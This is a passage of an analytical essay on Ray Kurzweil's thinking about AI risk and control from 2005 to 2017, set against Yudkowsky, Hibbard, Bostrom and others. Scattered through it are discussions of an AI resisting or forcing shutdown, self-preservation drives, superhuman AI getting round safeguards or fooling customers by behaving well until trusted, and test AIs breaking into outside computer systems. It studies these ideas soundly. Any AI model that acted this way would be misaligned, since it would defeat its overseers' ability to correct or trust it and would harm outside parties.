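AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Horne still saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

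His colleague David Chismon thought attackers would benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders could not yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an automated attack goes wrong, whereas a hospital or bank that lets an AI system rearrange its network may shut itself down. Kurzweil's analogy allows for a continuing race and even temporary setbacks, but it assumes that both sides can adopt new technology at about the same speed.

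The NCSC's November assessment may also become outdated quickly, because it concerned tools that exploit known weaknesses. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test devised by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the designers had planted no flaw in the test, and that the NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours. Good practice protects less well against an attacker who can discover unknown weaknesses.

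After two decades, the analogy holds for computer networks, which have survived and whose benefits still greatly exceed the damage. It gives much less support to Kurzweil's hopes for biology and nanotechnology. A company can restore its files from a backup, so a defence that stops nearly every attack is a good one. But with a self-copying organism or machine that kills the people it reaches, one successful attack in a thousand could be catastrophic.

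Kurzweil acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2005, when he wrote that he could not be as confident about biotechnology as about software. He blamed regulation for slowing medical defences, but biology slows them too. A programmer can test a repair on a thousand computers in an afternoon, while a vaccine has to go through human trials and then be manufactured. Lighter rules would shorten that process, but it would still be slower than a software update.

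### The forecast of antiviral nanobots

Kurzweil expected the first link in his chain, "fully effective antiviral technologies based on nanobots", during the 2020s. He thought society would have to start deploying defences against hostile nanobots in the late 2010s. In a note, he supports the first forecast with Freitas's design, published in 2001, for "microbivores", artificial versions of the white blood cells that swallow germs. The design was theoretical, and nobody knew how to manufacture the machine.

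At the end of 2026, no such machine is in medical use, and no hostile nanobots have appeared. Medicine has progressed by less direct means. The first drug based on RNA interference reached patients in 2018, but it treats a rare inherited disease. Two of the main Covid-19 vaccines used tiny particles of fat, which are nanotechnology in a modest sense, to carry genetic instructions into cells. These particles cannot recognise or seek out a virus, so the vaccines rely on the body's immune system to fight it.

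The forecast looks very likely to fail, although three years of the decade remain and AI may speed up the work. It requires a complete and reliable defence against viruses in general, built from devices that nobody has yet produced. Kurzweil was right that new biological tools would greatly speed up the response to an outbreak, but he was much too optimistic about how soon they would remove the danger.

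The delay also changes the order in which the dangers arrive. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to provide a defence against engineered viruses before strong AI was needed to defend against nanotechnology. AI has instead advanced far ahead of nanobots, so society faces the danger from AI, the last on his list, while it is still vulnerable to engineered viruses, the first. AI might reduce that vulnerability by designing medicines and vaccines without nanobots, but it might also help someone design a pathogen before the defences are ready.

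## Strong AI as the exception in the 2005 book

Kurzweil proposes building defences against engineered viruses and hostile nanobots before those threats arrive. He does not extend this remedy to strong AI, although he ranks strong AI as the most serious danger. "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control," he writes, so the methods for controlling nanotechnology will not work on strong AI. On page 420 he adds that "there will be no absolute protection against strong AI".

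His defence programme calls for governments to fund early work on defences against AI and to increase that funding as strong AI gets closer. But in the programme's last item, he warns that everything before it "will be inadequate to deal with the danger" from AI that goes wrong. He explains that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one.

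The broadcast architecture illustrates his reasoning. It requires a nanobot to fetch its copying instructions from a central server. This safeguard works only because the nanobot lacks the intelligence to find a way around it. An intelligent machine might steal the instructions, deceive the people who run the server, or design a replicator that does not need it.

This weakens the rest of the programme, because Kurzweil expects strong AI to provide the final defence against nanobots. In an imaginary conversation, his character says that AI will be clever enough to keep protective technologies ahead of destructive ones. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, remarks that this assumes the AI is on humanity's side. Kurzweil's character replies "Indeed", and the chapter ends without discussing the point further.

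Kurzweil's claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superhuman AI is easy to accept, but he treats it as if it meant that no technical strategy is workable, which does not follow. He admits that every safeguard on nanobots would fail against a sufficiently skilled opponent, and he wants those safeguards anyway. He could answer that an AI would keep getting cleverer until it had outgrown any safeguard. That is persuasive about barriers, which hold only as long as the AI is unable to defeat them, but less so about attempts to shape the AI's goals, or to test and correct it while it is still no cleverer than its makers. Kurzweil expects AI to improve in many small steps, so there should be time for such testing.

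### What Kurzweil offers instead

Kurzweil relies mainly on the market. He believes that an open free-market system, "in which each step is subject to market acceptance", gives technology the best chance of embodying widely held human values. He calls the argument subtle and does not spell it out, but it seems to be that many companies would develop AI in small increments, and customers would reject versions that harmed them or behaved in ways they disliked. Companies would build each new version on what customers had accepted, so the AI that finally exceeded human intelligence would descend from a long line of systems that people chose. By contrast, he thinks that control through "secretive government programs", together with underground development, would probably allow the dangerous applications to become dominant.

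He also argues that AI will be part of the infrastructure of civilisation, and eventually of people's bodies and brains, rather than a separate party with interests of its own, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". This argument depends partly on his counting any intelligence that derives from human civilisation as human, whatever it runs on. He made the same argument in a talk in New York that November. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), he said that intelligent machines were "emerging from within our civilization" and were not an alien invasion.

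In the same talk he agreed that an AI that was malevolent and more intelligent than people would be "obviously a danger". He said that strategies for defence existed, called the subject complicated, and then discussed the success of antivirus software. He said all the dangers had to do with self-replication. That is true of viruses and gray goo, but in the book Kurzweil worries that AI would outwit people, which a single machine could do without copying itself.

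Finally, Kurzweil wants society to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity now, so that future AI will inherit these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof" but the main means available at the time. The strategy has some merit, because developers now train AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing, and the systems absorb values from the society around them. But they also absorb its prejudices and deceptions, and a system that can describe tolerance accurately may not practise it.

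Kurzweil's account also implies that the merger would protect people only temporarily. He expects a "postbiological era" to follow the period when biological and machine intelligence are joined, and says of it only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". A few sentences later he concedes that people do not seem to agree on what those values should be.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a correct first design

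Kurzweil contrasts his approach with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. Yudkowsky called the goal friendly AI, meaning AI that on the whole benefits humanity and continues to do so as it improves itself. Kurzweil reports Yudkowsky's view that nobody could recall a self-improving AI after its release, so its makers would have to "get it right the first time", with "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the initial design. Kurzweil considers such proposals useful for discussion but thinks no strategy available in 2005 could "absolutely ensure" that future AI would embody human ethics.

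His summary makes Yudkowsky's standard sound more hopeless than it was. When a correspondent asked who had ever got anything right the first time, Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that zero errors was an improbable goal, but he thought that zero nonrecoverable errors "should be doable". While an AI is still stupid, its programmers can go back and correct their mistakes. Once it is smart, it can recognise the mistakes itself, provided that it wants to.

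*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which Kurzweil published on his website and cites in the book, explains how an AI could come to want this. Yudkowsky imagines an AI in a car factory whose highest goal is to paint cars green. The factory then decides to make red cars instead. If the AI treats its goal as absolutely correct, it will predict that changing the goal would lead to fewer green cars, and it will resist the change even without malice or a survival instinct.

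Yudkowsky's solution is to make the AI uncertain about its goals. If programmers tell an AI that the sky is blue and later add that it is purple at night, the AI should revise its belief, because it knows that they were its only source. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to hold its goals in the same way, as its best estimate of what the programmers intended. It would then treat a correction as useful information. He set out the full design in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

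Yudkowsky and Kurzweil agreed that people could not contain a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thought elaborate restraints would miss the point, since "if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". But he concluded that everything depended on the design, while Kurzweil concluded that design could not be enough. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) asked for a tested model of the AI that assigned essentially all probability to friendly outcomes. Nobody had such a model, and Kurzweil was right to doubt that one would soon exist.

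Yudkowsky was also too confident. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with building it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that he has since described most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

However, Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that more computing power makes AI easier to create but does not make it easier to ensure that AI is friendly. This is awkward for Kurzweil. If he is right that computing becomes exponentially cheaper, AI gets easier to create every year while friendliness remains as hard as before, and a society that waits for the market to solve friendliness will be able to create AI before it knows how to make it friendly. Yudkowsky therefore wanted researchers to start work on friendliness at once, and to develop friendly AI before nanotechnology, because a benevolent AI could help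 make nanotechnology safe.

The idea of an unrecallable AI also directly conflicts with the market argument. Customers usually discover a product's faults by using it, and companies improve it after it fails. Market acceptance is therefore a form of trial and error, and Kurzweil had written earlier in the chapter that society cannot rely on trial and error with existential risks.

### Hibbard's review

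Hibbard was broadly sympathetic to Kurzweil. He accepted that the coming technologies promised enormous benefits, and the first version of his review, posted on Amazon, gave the book four stars out of five. He also sent that version to a mailing list on 4 October 2005 as *RE: Kurzweil reviewed in the Wall Street Journal*. In it, he complained that Kurzweil had described the threats from genetics and nanotechnology in detail but had not adequately addressed those from AI.

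He found it "puzzling" that the section on dangers (pages 397 to 400) contained no scenario for AI. For nanotechnology, by contrast, Kurzweil describes gray goo, "gray plankton" that would feed on carbon in the sea, "gray dust" that would live on airborne particles and sunlight, and "gray lichens" that would consume rocks.

Kurzweil could reply that he discusses AI later in the chapter and calls it the most serious danger. He could add that nobody can calculate what a greater intelligence would do. The gray-goo estimate depends on chemistry and doubling times, and there are no comparable figures for an AI's plans.

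This is a fair excuse for leaving out a calculation, but Kurzweil could still have described a scenario. His previous book had quoted one, Kaczynski's account of people handing over decisions until they could no longer switch the machines off. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) later described much the same process, along with a second in which AI suddenly becomes far more numerous or intelligent. They write that this might happen if researchers discover how to run AI on much less hardware, if AI designs ever faster hardware, or if it learns to improve its own software.

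All of these scenarios fit easily into Kurzweil's theory of progress, but they call for different precautions. Gradual dependence gives society years to notice and respond, while a sudden jump might leave no time. Without any scenario, Kurzweil cannot judge whether market acceptance would work fast enough.

Hibbard also objected to the claim that AI will reflect human values because it will be us. "But which of us?" he asked. He expected the answer to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and "the rest of us later if they allow it". He wrote that one could use the same argument against regulating nuclear weapons, since people build and control those too. He feared that unregulated AI would extend military and economic competition until the differences in intelligence between people exceeded those between people and their pets. He thought the public should know this and have a choice before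 it happens.

Kurzweil gave his best answer to this at the Council on Foreign Relations, where an audience member asked about the gap between the haves and the have-nots. She suggested that a ten-year delay in spreading a technology matters much more when progress is exponential. Kurzweil agreed, but said the delay was shrinking. At the time, a technology took about ten years to pass from rich early adopters to almost everyone. He expected this to fall to five years within a decade and to two or three years within two decades.

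If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a ten-year lead is worth a factor of about 1,000, a five-year lead a factor of 32, and a lead of two or three years a factor of four to eight. On these assumptions, a shorter lead would narrow the gap a great deal, even as the technology became far more powerful. Kurzweil added that the rich pay high prices for early versions that work badly. His example was AIDS drugs, whose price in poor countries had fallen from about $20,000 per patient per year to about $100.

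The reply works well for consumer goods. A telephone company, for example, wants as many customers as it can find. But a government or company with a temporary lead in intelligence could use it to make the lead permanent, which is why Hibbard added "if they allow it". Kurzweil's example also relies on more than the market. He acknowledged that $100 a year was still too much for many patients, and that charities, foundations and governments paid for the drugs.

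The reply also leaves open whose values the AI would have. Even if everyone eventually gets the technology, the first people to merge with it will make choices that bind those who come later, and on Kurzweil's dates human-level AI arrives some years before anyone can merge with it. Merger may still be part of a sensible response. Sotala and Yampolskiy include both merger and regulation among the most promising measures for the medium term. Kurzweil treats the prospect of merger as a reason to do without special controls on AI, but merger does not necessarily make those controls unnecessary.

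After Kurzweil and Joy published their article on the 1918 influenza genome, Hibbard expanded his review. He now contrasted the open market Kurzweil wanted for AI with the secretive government programmes he thought Kurzweil and Joy preferred for viruses. He added that Kurzweil surely did not believe an open market would have managed nuclear weapons better.

Hibbard slightly misdescribed the article. In a passage the Foresight Institute quoted, Kurzweil and Joy ask for international agreements "by scientific organizations" and leave the role of governments open for discussion. Kurzweil could also argue that the cases differ, because a genome is a complete recipe that someone could use without understanding it, while AI in 2005 was a broad field of research with no recipe to hide. This distinction has since weakened, because a finished AI model is a computer file that anyone with a copy can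 run on suitable machines.

Hibbard wanted AI regulated by collective agreement among citizens, as democratic countries regulate other dangerous technologies, with an effort to extend the regulation internationally. He did not want secrecy. Kurzweil presents a choice between an open market and secretive government programmes, which leaves out most of what governments do about safety. Aviation authorities and medicines regulators work largely in public, and companies in both industries compete under their rules. Kurzweil himself writes elsewhere in the chapter that safety regulation "will remain appropriate".

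Hibbard also noticed that Kurzweil, in his replies to critics, discusses regulation only as a possible obstacle to progress. Kurzweil argues that rules do not slow technology much, comparing them to stones in a stream. If he is right, he has less reason to fear rules for AI.

### AI that does not want to escape

Hibbard's last objection was to Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard wrote that this is not true if people design the greater intelligence "to not want to circumvent protective measures". Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001 and later illustrated it with Gandhi. However clever Gandhi was, he would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. In the same way, a more intelligent AI would be better at protecting the values it already has.

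Hibbard accepted that some people would build machines with other values. He proposed developing compliant AIs that could help detect and eliminate those machines. He pointed out that Kurzweil recommends the same policy for viruses and nanobots, however difficult the defence may be.

Kurzweil's best reply is that nobody knew how to give an AI the right values, and Hibbard's own work supports this. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from people's faces, voices and behaviour, and then try to increase it. Yudkowsky thought this could end in disaster. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he describes an AI that learns from examples of smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and its designers conclude that the method works. When it becomes intelligent enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it fills the universe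 with tiny smiling faces.

Hibbard had objected that such a machine would have to be brilliant in general but absurdly stupid at recognising human emotions. Yudkowsky answers that the machine would not be making a mistake. It might understand perfectly well that its designers had wanted happy people, but its training would have given it a different goal, and intelligence alone would not change that goal. This seems logically right, although it does not show how likely such a result is. Hibbard later published a note on what he called the error in his 2001 column.

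Even the narrower aim of making an AI accept being switched off turned out to be difficult. Burden and colleagues summarise an analysis of an AI that has a shutdown button and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Its designers have to decide how much it should value being shut down. If they set the value too low, the AI will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if they set it too high, it will misbehave so that people have to press it. If they try to make it indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

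These difficulties show that Hibbard's option was not ready for use in 2005, but they do not support Kurzweil's claim that no such option could work. Researchers have since put much more effort into Hibbard's approach than into Kurzweil's. The field of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, grew largely out of the work Kurzweil had called useful for discussion. Its methods are still imperfect, but developers can measure where they fail and improve them, which is not possible with a general policy of fostering tolerance.

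### The market argument in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil returned to the market argument in 2024, when there was a large market in which to examine it. The best case for it is that businesses lose money when AI behaves badly. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers false legal advice may lose its reputation and face penalties, so it has a reason to pay more for a reliable model. Tsoy (2026) uses this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* to introduce a mathematical model of one AI developer supplying several competing firms.

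In the model, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates fees with the firms, which can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Each unit costs a firm a + b/n^β to produce, where n is the amount of safety data, b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. If β is one half, for example, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

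Tsoy finds that competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each firm tries to be safer than the others. The developer also benefits, even if nobody blames it for accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. This is close to the mechanism Kurzweil needs, in which customers' preferences pass up the supply chain to the company that builds the AI.

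The developer may still spend too little on safety training, because it pays the whole cost but shares the benefits with the firms when they negotiate the fee. Under subscription fees, and as long as the firms do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer provides only a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the safety training that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ is how well its safety data carry over to the firms' tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are one half, the developer provides a quarter of the best amount. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it lowers the profits that pay for it.

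Tsoy's model describes incentives and contains no sales figures, so it shows how the market could reward safety but not how much it does. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, as Tsoy states, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. Kurzweil offers market acceptance as protection against the most dangerous technology in his book, but Tsoy's results support it only against everyday failures such as unreliable chatbots.

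Companies have weaker incentives to prevent larger dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, describes a standard market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI would fall on people who neither buy nor sell it. A company that delays a model to test it further also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence about how well these work over the long term.

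Two legal analyses reach similar conclusions about the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that developers may have some profit motive to make AI safe if customers or regulators demand it, but warns that fierce competition may distort their calculations. OpenAI had expressed a similar concern in its charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

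*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further and argues that competition is already driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk. One of its examples is OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, the only group in the company dedicated to the safety and control of future superhuman systems. Customers had no reason to punish the decision, because the team was working on a problem that the models they were buying did not yet have.

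In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that AI systems under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The harm occurred before market acceptance could filter out unsafe systems, and the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests. Kurzweil could point out that the companies now have a strong commercial reason to prevent a repeat, since customers will not want agents that attack strangers. But a market can correct such failures only after they happen, which is tolerable for a break-in that the victim survives.

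Kurzweil's own premise also weakens the market argument. If a superhuman AI could get round any technical safeguard, it could presumably also fool its customers, who are less intelligent than it is, by behaving well for as long as it needed them to keep buying it. Yudkowsky's smiling-face machine would not need to deceive anyone, because every early version would please its customers and its makers would take good sales as proof that its values were sound.

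Other market mechanisms might do better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would insist on minimum precautions, and dangerous projects would become more expensive before anybody was hurt. No insurer could pay a claim after human extinction, so the scheme would work best for disasters that most of society would survive. It would also need a law compelling every developer to buy insurance, which makes it closer to Hibbard's collectively agreed regulation than to the open market Kurzweil had in mind.

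## Kurzweil and the growing concern about AI, 2006 to 2022

Kurzweil did not think anyone could guarantee friendly AI, but he soon joined the organisation that was trying to build it. By January 2008 he was one of five directors of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute was small and planned to spend about $391,000 a year, a little under half of it on research. Over the following years, concern about AI spread from groups like this to famous scientists and businesspeople, and Kurzweil increasingly responded to it.

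### The Singularity Summits

His most visible work with the Institute was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that regularly drew more than 800 people. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the founders as MIRI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The press release *Singularity Summit 2008* names Tyler Emerson instead of MIRI, which is compatible because Emerson was the Institute's executive director. In a note in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson described the first Summit, in May 2006, as a Stanford University event co-sponsored by the Institute and Kurzweil's website, among others.

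Kurzweil took part in all seven Summits from 2006 to 2012. To judge by their titles, most of his talks were about progress in computing and how the brain works. Other speakers dealt more directly with danger. In 2006 Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could bring them into competition with people. The argument holds for almost any goal an AI might have, since it can achieve little if somebody switches it off. Bostrom later developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence, which Burden and colleagues count among the main ideas of the early field.

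Kurzweil joined the 2007 Summit by video link. According to Bailey's (2007) summary in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, he expected instead that AIs would not take over, because people would have turned themselves into superintelligent AIs. The Summits also attracted people who wanted to build such systems, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Kurzweil helped bring research on AI risk to a large audience but contributed little to the research itself.

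### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people were calling the Singularity. In an essay from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) uses "accelerating change" for Kurzweil's view that technology improves along smooth, predictable curves. The writer Vernor Vinge held that nobody can predict what happens after minds surpass the human level, because doing so would take a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky himself favoured the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965. In this view, if people create minds cleverer than their own, those minds can design still cleverer ones.

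Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of these ideas supported one another but the strong versions conflicted. Anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099 assumes that progress will continue at its old pace after machines have taken over the research. Kurzweil makes a similar assumption over a shorter period when he extends his curves from human-level AI in 2029 to the Singularity in 2045.

Yudkowsky compares the strong version of an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads, on average, to k further improvements of similar size. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the number of improvements per round keeps growing, and fifty rounds after the first it is about 117 times as large.

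If k is constant and above one, this growth is exponential, like Kurzweil's, so the time each round takes matters more than the shape of the curve. When k is 1.1, the number of improvements doubles about every seven rounds. That would take seven years if human researchers needed a year for each round, but only a week if machines finished a round in a day. Yudkowsky told the Summit that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Research also requires experiments and chip manufacturing, which would not speed up nearly as much, so the figure is an upper limit on how sudden the change could be.

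Researchers distinguish a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, from a hard takeoff, which is much faster. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge used Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec all thought a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer.

The main reason is that people would have time to correct mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a gradual takeoff, the danger would become obvious before the situation was desperate. People could test AIs slightly below the human level and involve governments, and they wouldn't need to get everything right in advance. Kurzweil's market argument depends on a gradual takeoff. In a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky's demand for a design without unrecoverable errors becomes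 much harder to avoid.

Smooth progress in AI can still leave people little time to respond. If the relevant ability doubles every year, a system with one-eighth of the ability it needs to escape human control will have enough in three years. Reducing Suffering, a website about preventing suffering, also points out that rogue AIs can take off slowly. People might see such a system coming and still fail to agree on what to do.

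Kurzweil told h+ (*Ray Kurzweil*, 2009) that AI would arrive through "thousands of little steps" and not in one leap. Progress since then has fit that description quite well, which supports his view of how AI would reach roughly human ability. That progress is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research on AI, because that stage is only beginning.

### The argument without Kurzweil's dates

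Kurzweil's fame made it easy to dismiss the danger of AI along with his forecasts. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book about threats to civilisation, put Kurzweil and Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Two works by philosophers and researchers close to the Summits showed that the argument about danger did not depend on Kurzweil's charts.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who spoke at the 2009 Summit, published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in 2010. He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will create human-level AI within centuries, more intelligent AI will follow soon afterwards, and this will lead to AI far beyond any human. The argument does not require Moore's law to continue, and Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. The argument depends mainly on whether an increase in intelligence brings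 a comparable increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain makes the next one harder to find, the process could level off.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute were even more explicit in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technology would improve exponentially or that progress in AI would accelerate. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI might well follow, and that it could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it. Several routes could lead to such AI, so the failure of one forecast would not remove the danger.

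This makes the danger depend much less on Kurzweil's record as a forecaster. If human-level AI arrived in 2079 instead of 2029, people would have fifty more years to prepare, but they would still have to give it acceptable goals.

Bostrom challenged Kurzweil's optimism more directly with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Kurzweil seems to believe nearly the opposite. In a late 2017 talk, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he said that evolution produces ever more knowledgeable, creative and beautiful entities. He described this as progress towards God, whom religions imagine as infinitely intelligent and infinitely loving.

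If love grew with intelligence, a superhuman AI would probably be kind. Kurzweil can point out that human societies have often become more humane as they became more knowledgeable. But humans start with social instincts, and an AI has nothing similar unless it acquires it in training. Evolution has also produced very successful parasites. Bostrom's thesis removes one reason for assuming that AI will not be hostile, though it does not imply that AI will be hostile.

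### The 2014 essay

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a wide audience in 2014. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat. Kurzweil answered them that December in a Time magazine article, "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". Its author note mentions his books but not his job at Google.

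Kurzweil does not deny in the essay that AI could become an existential threat. He replies that it would not be the first, and recalls sheltering under his school desk during nuclear drills as a child. Humanity has survived such threats so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because any civilisation able to examine its own history must have survived.

He then argues that AI is in the hands of one or two billion people, rather than under the control of one or two groups as in films. He expected it to enhance virtually everyone's mental abilities within a decade. By the end of 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, so he was broadly right about its spread. But using AI doesn't give people control over it. A few companies train the strongest models and decide how they behave, and a customer with a smartphone cannot change a model's goals.

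Wide distribution makes it harder for a dictator or a single company to keep AI's power for itself, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Kurzweil had recognised this in 2005, when he and Joy wanted to keep the genome of the 1918 flu virus from the public. In the essay, however, he treats access by billions of people only as a reassurance.

Kurzweil also relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which he summarizes as showing that over six centuries the rate of death in war has fallen by a factor of several hundred and the murder rate by a factor in the tens. He thinks people believe the opposite because they now hear much more about the violence that remains. He therefore concludes that the best way to keep AI safe is to improve "our human governance and social institutions".

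The decline in violence is much more relevant to how people will use AI against one another than to an AI that pursues a goal nobody intended, since such an AI might not share the customs that made people less violent. A falling average is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Kurzweil told h+ in 2009 that "painful episodes" were more likely than extinction, and he gave the Second World War, with its 60 million dead, as an example of what technology can make worse.

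His third source of reassurance is the record of biotechnology since the 1975 Asilomar conference. He writes that its guidelines had worked very well for 39 years, with no significant problems, accidental or intentional. In 2017 he went further and said that the abuse or accidental misuse of biotechnology had harmed no one. Both statements are too strong. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in an American gene-therapy trial after researchers injected him with an engineered virus. The guidelines also did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme. They were a real achievement, but they worked well only among scientists who wanted to follow them.

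For AI, Kurzweil suggests that developers clearly define each program's mission and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Encryption could help keep a system away from criminals, although his 2005 book had pointed out how easily people broke similar protections on music files. Encryption would not help if the authorised system had the wrong goals. Kurzweil adds that "we do have time to devise ethical standards", because human-level AI was still fifteen years away even on his own forecast. Twelve of those years have passed, and developers have many standards, but their methods for making AI systems follow them are still unreliable.

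The South African philosopher Bert Olivier replied on the website Thought Leader that human governance would be meaningless if AI escaped human control, as Hawking feared. This is a good objection, and Kurzweil had made much the same point in 2005, when he wrote that intelligence is inherently impossible to control. He could answer that institutions matter most before that happens, while people still decide which systems to build. But then he would need to explain which decisions they should make, and the essay gives few details.

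Olivier also argued that an AI would be unsympathetic to humans because it uses binary logic, whereas human thought is embodied and works with analogies and imprecise information. This objection is weaker. Computers store information in binary form, but their programs can handle ambiguity, as modern language models do. An AI might still lack sympathy for people, but its goals and training would be the reason.

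### The 2017 Asilomar principles

Kurzweil had been asking for a version of the Asilomar guidelines for AI since at least 2009. In the h+ interview he repeated his view that there is "no purely technical solution" to unfriendly AI, but he also called for ethical standards for AI developers. This was a modest change from 2005, when he had relied mainly on the market.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risks, brought AI researchers, business leaders and philosophers to the same conference centre. They discussed a long list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Some cover familiar matters such as privacy and legal responsibility. Under others, developers should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety, should design highly autonomous systems whose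 goals match human values, and should place strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself. Another is that catastrophic and existential risks should be planned for in proportion to their expected impact.

Kurzweil attended the conference and joined Musk, Bostrom, Chalmers and Hassabis on a panel about superintelligence. When he described the conference to the Council on Foreign Relations later that year, he spoke as a participant and did not claim to have written any of the principles. He reported that most attendees expected human-level AI in twenty to thirty years, not much later than the date he had predicted.

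The principles are hard to reconcile with his 2005 book. He had written that no technical strategy could deal with strong AI, but there is little point in asking for strict controls and well-designed goals unless technical work can help. By 2017 he had moved closer to the view that it can. He told the Council that AI systems pick up prejudices from the people they learn from, and that researchers could correct this until the systems were less biased than those people. Removing a known prejudice is much easier than controlling a superhuman AI, but both require developers to change what a system has learned.

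Kurzweil called the original Asilomar conference "a good model for how to proceed", and said that many of biotechnology's guidelines had become law and that this should be the goal. The 2017 AI principles were much weaker. They created agreement about what mattered, but they had no deadlines, tests or penalties, and each company could decide for itself whether it was complying. Nobody had to stop any work while the participants discussed them, whereas the biologists of 1975 had already paused the experiments in question. The American government later made its research grants conditional on following the biologists' rules.

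In the same talk, Kurzweil said that banning AI or slowing it down was extreme and "really not the right approach". He had been more flexible in 2005, when he accepted that short, targeted moratoriums might sometimes be necessary. He now said that people should move from delight at new technology, through alarm at its dangers, to a "moral imperative" to continue, because only further progress could overcome poverty, disease and environmental damage.

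He also recommended open-source data and algorithms, and said that Google had put all its AI algorithms in the public domain through TensorFlow. This was an overstatement, because TensorFlow is a free set of tools for building AI systems, and Google kept many of its most valuable models and data private.

### The interviews of 2017 and 2022

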